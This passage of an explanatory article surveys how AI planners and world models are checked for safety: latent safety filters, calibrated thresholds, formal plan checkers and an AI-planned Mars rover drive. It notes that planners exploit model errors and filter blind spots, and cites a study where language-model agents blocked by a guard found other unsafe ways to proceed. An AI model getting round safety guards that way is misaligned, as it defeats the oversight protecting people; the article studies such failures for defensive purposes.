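The numbers in a latent state have no stated meaning, and no single one has to correspond to the battery level or to an obstacle. An engineer can write the rule "battery above 20%" for an MDP because one of its variables is the battery level. A similar rule for a latent state needs a probe, another trained component that extracts the information and can be wrong. Checking every possible latent state is also infeasible. A state of 192 numbers, the size used in a maze experiment described below, has 10¹⁹² possible values even if each number takes only ten levels.

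Prediction errors also build up over the length of a plan. Suppose each step adds an error of size ε and enlarges all earlier errors by 20%. After n steps the total is

ε · (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

which is about 7.4ε after five steps and 470ε after 25. Errors can also shrink, for instance when a vehicle settles to rest whatever its exact starting speed. Near a hazard they tend to grow, because a small difference in position decides whether the vehicle hits something.

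The planner makes these errors worse by searching among them, which is the optimiser's curse with about 9,000 options per plan.

### When longer planning makes plans worse

Tian and colleagues measured this effect by executing the current plan in a simulator after every round of the search. In one task, an agent had to get from one room to another through a door. The plans solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance to the goal kept falling. The plan after 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

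In seven of the 13 tested combinations of world model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the search had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. In the task with the door, part of the cause was that the position labels in the training set did not match the images.

Tian and colleagues could not reliably separate failing plans from successful ones using the world model's predicted distance to the goal or several measures of how unusual its predicted states looked. In the task with the door, the predicted distance scored 0.51 and the best of the other measures based on predictions scored 0.56, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Limiting actions to the range in the training data helped only partly, because a plan can combine ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the network predicts wrongly.

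Their remedy, the round-trip check, trains a second small network to infer the actions that led from one latent state to the next. The planner runs this network on the predicted states and penalises any plan whose actions do not match the inferred ones. The check compares only the sum of the actions in each predicted step, because each step covers five actions and many sets of five lead to the same place. Success after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning took at most 3.1% longer. With a different planner and world model, success rose from 56% to 94%.

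The check improves the planner but proves nothing about any single plan, and roughly a quarter of the plans in the task with the door still failed. The failure of the model's own scores matters more for verification, because a team that uses the world model to judge whether a plan is safe will tend to repeat the error that made the planner choose it. The team has to test the finished plans, made with the full search, outside the model that produced them.

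### Safety filters that work on latent states

A runtime guard needs to know from which states a fallback can still keep the vehicle safe. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn this from images. People label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a function l(z) that is negative for failures. A second network then learns V(z), the lowest value that l will reach if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on:

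V(z) = min { l(z), max over a of V(f(z, a)) }

If V is negative, failure is inevitable according to the model. The filter predicts the state each proposed action would lead to. If V in that state is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a learned safety policy takes over.

In one simulated task, a robot arm must lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking the red ones over. In a recording of a failed attempt, the value function flagged step 14, when the red blocks had just begun to tip, while the classifier flagged step 28, when they had fallen. A red block fell in 18 of 50 runs (36%) without the filter and 10 of 50 (20%) with it, and the success rate rose from 64% to 80%. With so few runs, some of that difference may be luck, and a 20% failure rate is far above the caps of 1% or less discussed earlier.

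Nakamura and colleagues also tested a simulated car for which they could compute the exact answer. Of the 250 starting states where safety was possible, the filter that used images kept the car safe in 240, and a filter with access to the car's true position did so in 246. Working from images therefore made the filter only slightly less effective in this simple case.

Errors in the world model carry over to the safety filter. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show a robot heading into a danger zone along a path unlike any in the training data. The model predicts that the robot will jump from there to a safe place, so the filter does not intervene. To address this, they train several predictors and treat states where the predictions differ as unsafe.

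Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the predictors share. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, added a slippery patch to a simulated driving task, where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Disagreement among the predictors stayed low until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal use a more direct signal, the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter draws a ball around each new prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest value of V inside the ball. The prediction error jumped when the car reached the slippery patch, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

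The radius adjusts itself. The user sets a target α for how often errors may exceed it, say 20%, and the program updates its working level αₜ after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + 0.05 · (0.2 − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which enlarges the ball, and a hit raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is a miss.

Cao and Bansal prove a bound on the share of misses, but it is loose with their settings. In their simulation of a robot arm, the bound over T steps is 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T and holds with 95% probability. Over 100 steps, this guarantees only that the prediction error stays inside the ball for at least 53% of the steps. The bound covers prediction errors, not accidents, and Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

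The evidence for its safety is therefore experimental. The study compared four filters by replaying recorded successes and failures in 480 runs on a real robot arm, which had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the camera images reached the model late, the study's own filter prevented twice as many failures as the best rival. Replays suit such comparisons because every filter faces the same motions, but they cannot show what happens when a planner reacts to the filter.

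### What a calibrated filter guarantees

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, distinguishes formal guarantees from statistical support and from empirical evidence. A filter can get statistical support from conformal calibration, which uses known dangerous actions to set the filter's threshold.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used 598 dangerous actions kept out of training to set the threshold of a safety filter. The filter gives each action a danger score and rejects it if the score reaches the threshold, which they set at the 11th lowest of the 598 scores. If a new dangerous action comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of 599 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is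 at most 11/599, or about 1.8%. This bound holds however poor the network is, but with a poor network the filter will also reject many safe actions.

One experiment tested three filters on a planner steering a simulated ball through a maze with one randomly placed block. The first filter used the planner's own latent state, the second used a latent state trained for both prediction and safety, and the third used a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger.

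| Filter's input | Dangerous actions accepted | Accepted among those the block made dangerous | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The last column comes from runs with the planner in control and counts only goals that the block did not cut off. Without a filter the planner also reached 72% of these goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a collision, compared with 7% with the separate encoder. A good safety filter therefore barely reduced the reward here, while the two worse ones roughly halved it.

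All three filters accept about 2% of dangerous actions, as intended, but the first accepts 15% of those that are dangerous because of the block. The block is visible in the images, but the planner's encoder dropped it. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and dangerous in the other. The first filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair. Its overall rate is low because it handles the walls well. An average over all hazards can therefore hide a filter's failure to detect one of them.

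The bound also applies to each dangerous action separately, so it does not cap the risk of a whole mission. The calibration data consisted of random actions, whereas a planner selects its actions by search. Mootz and colleagues leave planned actions to future work. This gap could matter a great deal, because a planner whose model included the filter would favour the dangerous actions that the filter scores as safe.

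### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general three-part framework for guarantees of this kind in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or proves a bound on the probability that it does, and others can check the proof.

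Model checking already follows this pattern on a small scale. The MDP is the world model, the temporal-logic rule is the specification, and a certificate like those Chatterjee and colleagues added to Storm is the checkable proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend the pattern to far more capable AI systems and far larger parts of the world. In their proposal, people can inspect and audit the world model, so a network that outputs unlabelled numbers would not be enough.

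The main objection is that nobody can model the world, or define harm, well enough for such a proof to mean much. An experiment in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) shows both difficulties on a small scale, although it was not designed to test the proposal. A simulated robot arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells, each 13.3 centimetres wide, and normally may not push it into the centre cell. The planner uses a world model and a probe to predict which pushes would break this rule, and discards them.

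With the rule in force, 64.7% of 400 runs complied, about six times as many as without it. When Waldner and colleagues gave the planner the cube's true position, 93% complied, so most of the remaining violations came from errors in prediction and perception. The average error was 3.1 centimetres, but in 1% of pushes it was at least 19 centimetres, more than the width of a cell.

Defining the harm was also difficult, even for a rule as simple as "Do not enter the centre cell", which can apply to the middle of the cube or to any part of it. When Waldner and colleagues scored the same runs both ways, 94.8% obeyed the rule for the middle of the cube and 65.5% obeyed it for the whole cube. A proof that used one definition would give little assurance under the other.

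Supporters of the proposal can reply that a world model can allow a range of behaviour, as robust MDPs and reachable sets do, instead of being exact. The proof then holds as long as the real behaviour stays within that range. When Waldner and colleagues added a margin of four centimetres around the cube, compliance rose to 88.7%. The margin did not cover the largest errors, and one wide enough to do so would block most routes on such a small grid.

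Another response is to compare the model with observations during operation and switch to a simple fallback when they diverge. Cao and Bansal's filter is a modest version of this. The method works for errors that show up before they do harm, so it would not help a rover that gets no sign its map is wrong until it reaches the edge of a cliff.

The proposal is most convincing for tasks with well-understood physics and harms that are easy to state, such as keeping the voltage in a power network within limits. The proofs about ACAS X advisories show what can be verified in such tasks, but they still depend on assumptions about how pilots respond. Nobody has a comparably precise specification for harms such as misleading people or destabilising a market.

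The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up these ideas in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. It aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would help people write models and specifications and then check other systems' proposed actions against them. The planned applications included energy and transport, where engineers already have good mathematical models.

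### Language models propose and checkers decide

A language model can write a plan from an ordinary description of a task, but it cannot guarantee that the plan works. Several groups therefore pass each plan to a formal checker. If the checker rejects the plan, it returns the reason and the language model tries again. Sha's sorting example divides the work in the same way. If the checker is correct, every accepted plan obeys the encoded rules, even when the language model is weak, though a weaker model produces an acceptable plan less often.

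*SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether feedback from a plan checker helps language models solve 500 planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks in a given order or delivering parcels. The checker was VAL, an established program that steps through a plan and confirms that each action is possible and that the last one reaches the goal. Without feedback, the largest of three language models solved 82.8% of the puzzles. When VAL checked each finished plan and returned its errors, for up to three rounds, the model solved 92.6%. If every attempt had succeeded independently with probability 0.828, three attempts would have solved 99.5%. The shortfall suggests that the model tends to repeat its mistakes on the same hard puzzles.

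Xu and colleagues also had VAL check the unfinished plans in the model's written reasoning. In one type of puzzle, the model had written a valid plan and then replaced it in 84% of the failures. Their system sends the model corrections as it writes and stops it as soon as a valid plan appears. Combined with the rounds of feedback, this raised success to 98.4%. A conventional planning program, Fast Downward, solved all 500 puzzles. The language models were small open ones based on DeepSeek-R1, so the percentages are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

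VAL gives only a yes or no, and these puzzles involve no chance. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses PRISM to check policies for MDPs. In its main task, a robot visits three places in order on a grid while an obstacle moves back and forth, and each move has a 30% chance of slipping to one side or the other. The language model writes a short list of rules, such as "take any move that brings the robot closer and cannot slip into the obstacle's path". PRISM computes the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement. If a list fails, the language model receives the states where failure is most likely and the rule responsible.

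A rule list can apply to many maps, but the system uses it on a new map only after PRISM has verified it there. Lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed on 91% of new random maps and 89% of new maps with a regular layout. Policies from reinforcement learning passed on 77% and 60%, respectively. Writing a list took about 13 minutes. Checking a stored list took about three seconds, and computing a new policy for each map with PRISM took 15 to 103 times as long.

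A rule list can make a model small enough to check by ruling out most actions and the states they lead to. PRISM could not build the full model for the longest version of a Pac-Man game, but it could check the part that a rule list allowed, which had 14.1 million states. But none of the lists met the requirement on the long games. At 50 steps, the permitted chance of being caught was less than one percentage point above the lowest possible, so only a nearly perfect policy would have passed.

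"Verified" here means only that a policy meets the thresholds. In the grid task, a policy had to avoid the moving obstacle with a probability of at least 70% on each of the three legs, so a verified policy may collide with it on up to 30% of runs during a single leg. The thresholds are minimums, and neither this system nor the one by Xu and colleagues looks for the plan with the highest expected reward.

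Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *VASO*, worked with real vehicles, a ground robot and a quadcopter. Their language model writes reusable skills, which contain instructions for making plans and a table that links the robot's readings and commands to the terms in the rules. One rule is

G (person_observed → X stop)

which requires the robot to stop at the step after it observes a person. The model checker NuSMV tests plans made with each skill against 11 such rules, and the language model revises the skill whenever a plan breaks one.

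| System | Task | Checker | Passed | Did not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 500 planning puzzles | VAL | 98.4% of puzzles | 1.6% |
| Arya and colleagues | New grid maps with random slips | PRISM | about 90% of maps | about 10% |
| Yang and colleagues | Ground robot and quadcopter | NuSMV | 97.2% compliance with the rules | 2.8% |

For the first two systems, the last column counts tasks that ended without an acceptable plan. If the team executes only accepted plans, these cases reduce reward but break no encoded rule. Yang and colleagues use the checker mainly to improve skills, so their 2.8% refers to violations that remain in the plans after training. A team could still run NuSMV on each new plan and reject those that fail.

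### A correct plan for the wrong problem

Each of these guarantees applies only to the task as encoded. Suppose a scientist asks a rover to be back before dark, and a language model encodes this as "back by 18:00". A checker that works correctly will accept a plan that returns at 17:50, even if the rover is in a valley where the sun sets at 17:20.

Such mistranslations may be common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a standard planning language kept the meaning of the original. The review rates the certainty of most findings in the field as very low, because each rests on one or two studies. Newer models may well do better, but a formal checker cannot catch these errors, because it receives only the translation.

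Errors in perception get past the checker in the same way. In a demonstration by Xu and colleagues, a vision-language model, which processes images as well as text, generated the starting positions of some blocks from a photograph. VAL then checked the plan from those positions. If the model had put a block in the wrong place, VAL would have approved a plan for an arrangement that didn't match the real one. Yang and colleagues make their guarantee conditional on the table of terms. If the camera software misses a pedestrian, "person_observed" is false, and a robot that drives on still satisfies the rule.

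Rejecting unsafe actions does not by itself produce useful behaviour either. Dantas and colleagues cite a study of language models that handle transactions with software tools, in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly, because the models found other unsafe ways to proceed. The study did not involve vehicles, but its result resembles the earlier example of the rover that repeatedly requests a blocked passage.

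### Claude plans two drives on Mars

On 8 and 10 December 2025, Perseverance made the first drives on another planet along routes planned by generative AI. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (JPL, 2026) describes the trial, which JPL ran with Anthropic, the maker of the language model Claude.

Human drivers had planned the routes of Mars rovers for 28 years. Drivers study images and terrain data, then sketch a path as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover starts a new set of instructions. In December, Claude did this planning. It used images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on a Mars orbiter, and slope data from digital elevation maps to identify bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, then produced a continuous path with waypoints.

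Engineers reviewed and edited the waypoints. They then ran the drive commands through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables before sending anything to Mars. Perseverance drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, which took two and a half hours. The rover's navigation software set the exact path between waypoints, so its tracks differed somewhat from Claude's route.

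JPL says it ran the simulation to make sure the instructions were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Such a simulation can show that the software accepts the commands and that the simulated rover stays within its limits on the simulated terrain. The 500,000 variables indicate how closely the engineers examined the simulated drive, not how many situations they tested.

The simulation could not show that its terrain matched the terrain on Mars. If an orbital image misses a sharp rock or a patch of soft sand, and the digital twin uses the same data, the simulated rover will drive over the spot without trouble. The engineers' review and the rover's own cameras offered some protection against such errors because they did not depend on Claude's reading of the images. The check also covered only two routes, not Claude as a planner, so it does not verify the next route Claude might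 propose. It also did not show that these two routes were better than the ones human drivers would have chosen.

The drives are weak evidence about reliability. Even if they were independent and typical, two successes would rule out only failure rates above about 78% per drive, at 95% confidence. They also tested Claude together with the engineers, the simulation and the rover's navigation. The drives do show that a language model can propose routes for a real mission without anyone having to trust it, if people and software check each route before the rover drives it.
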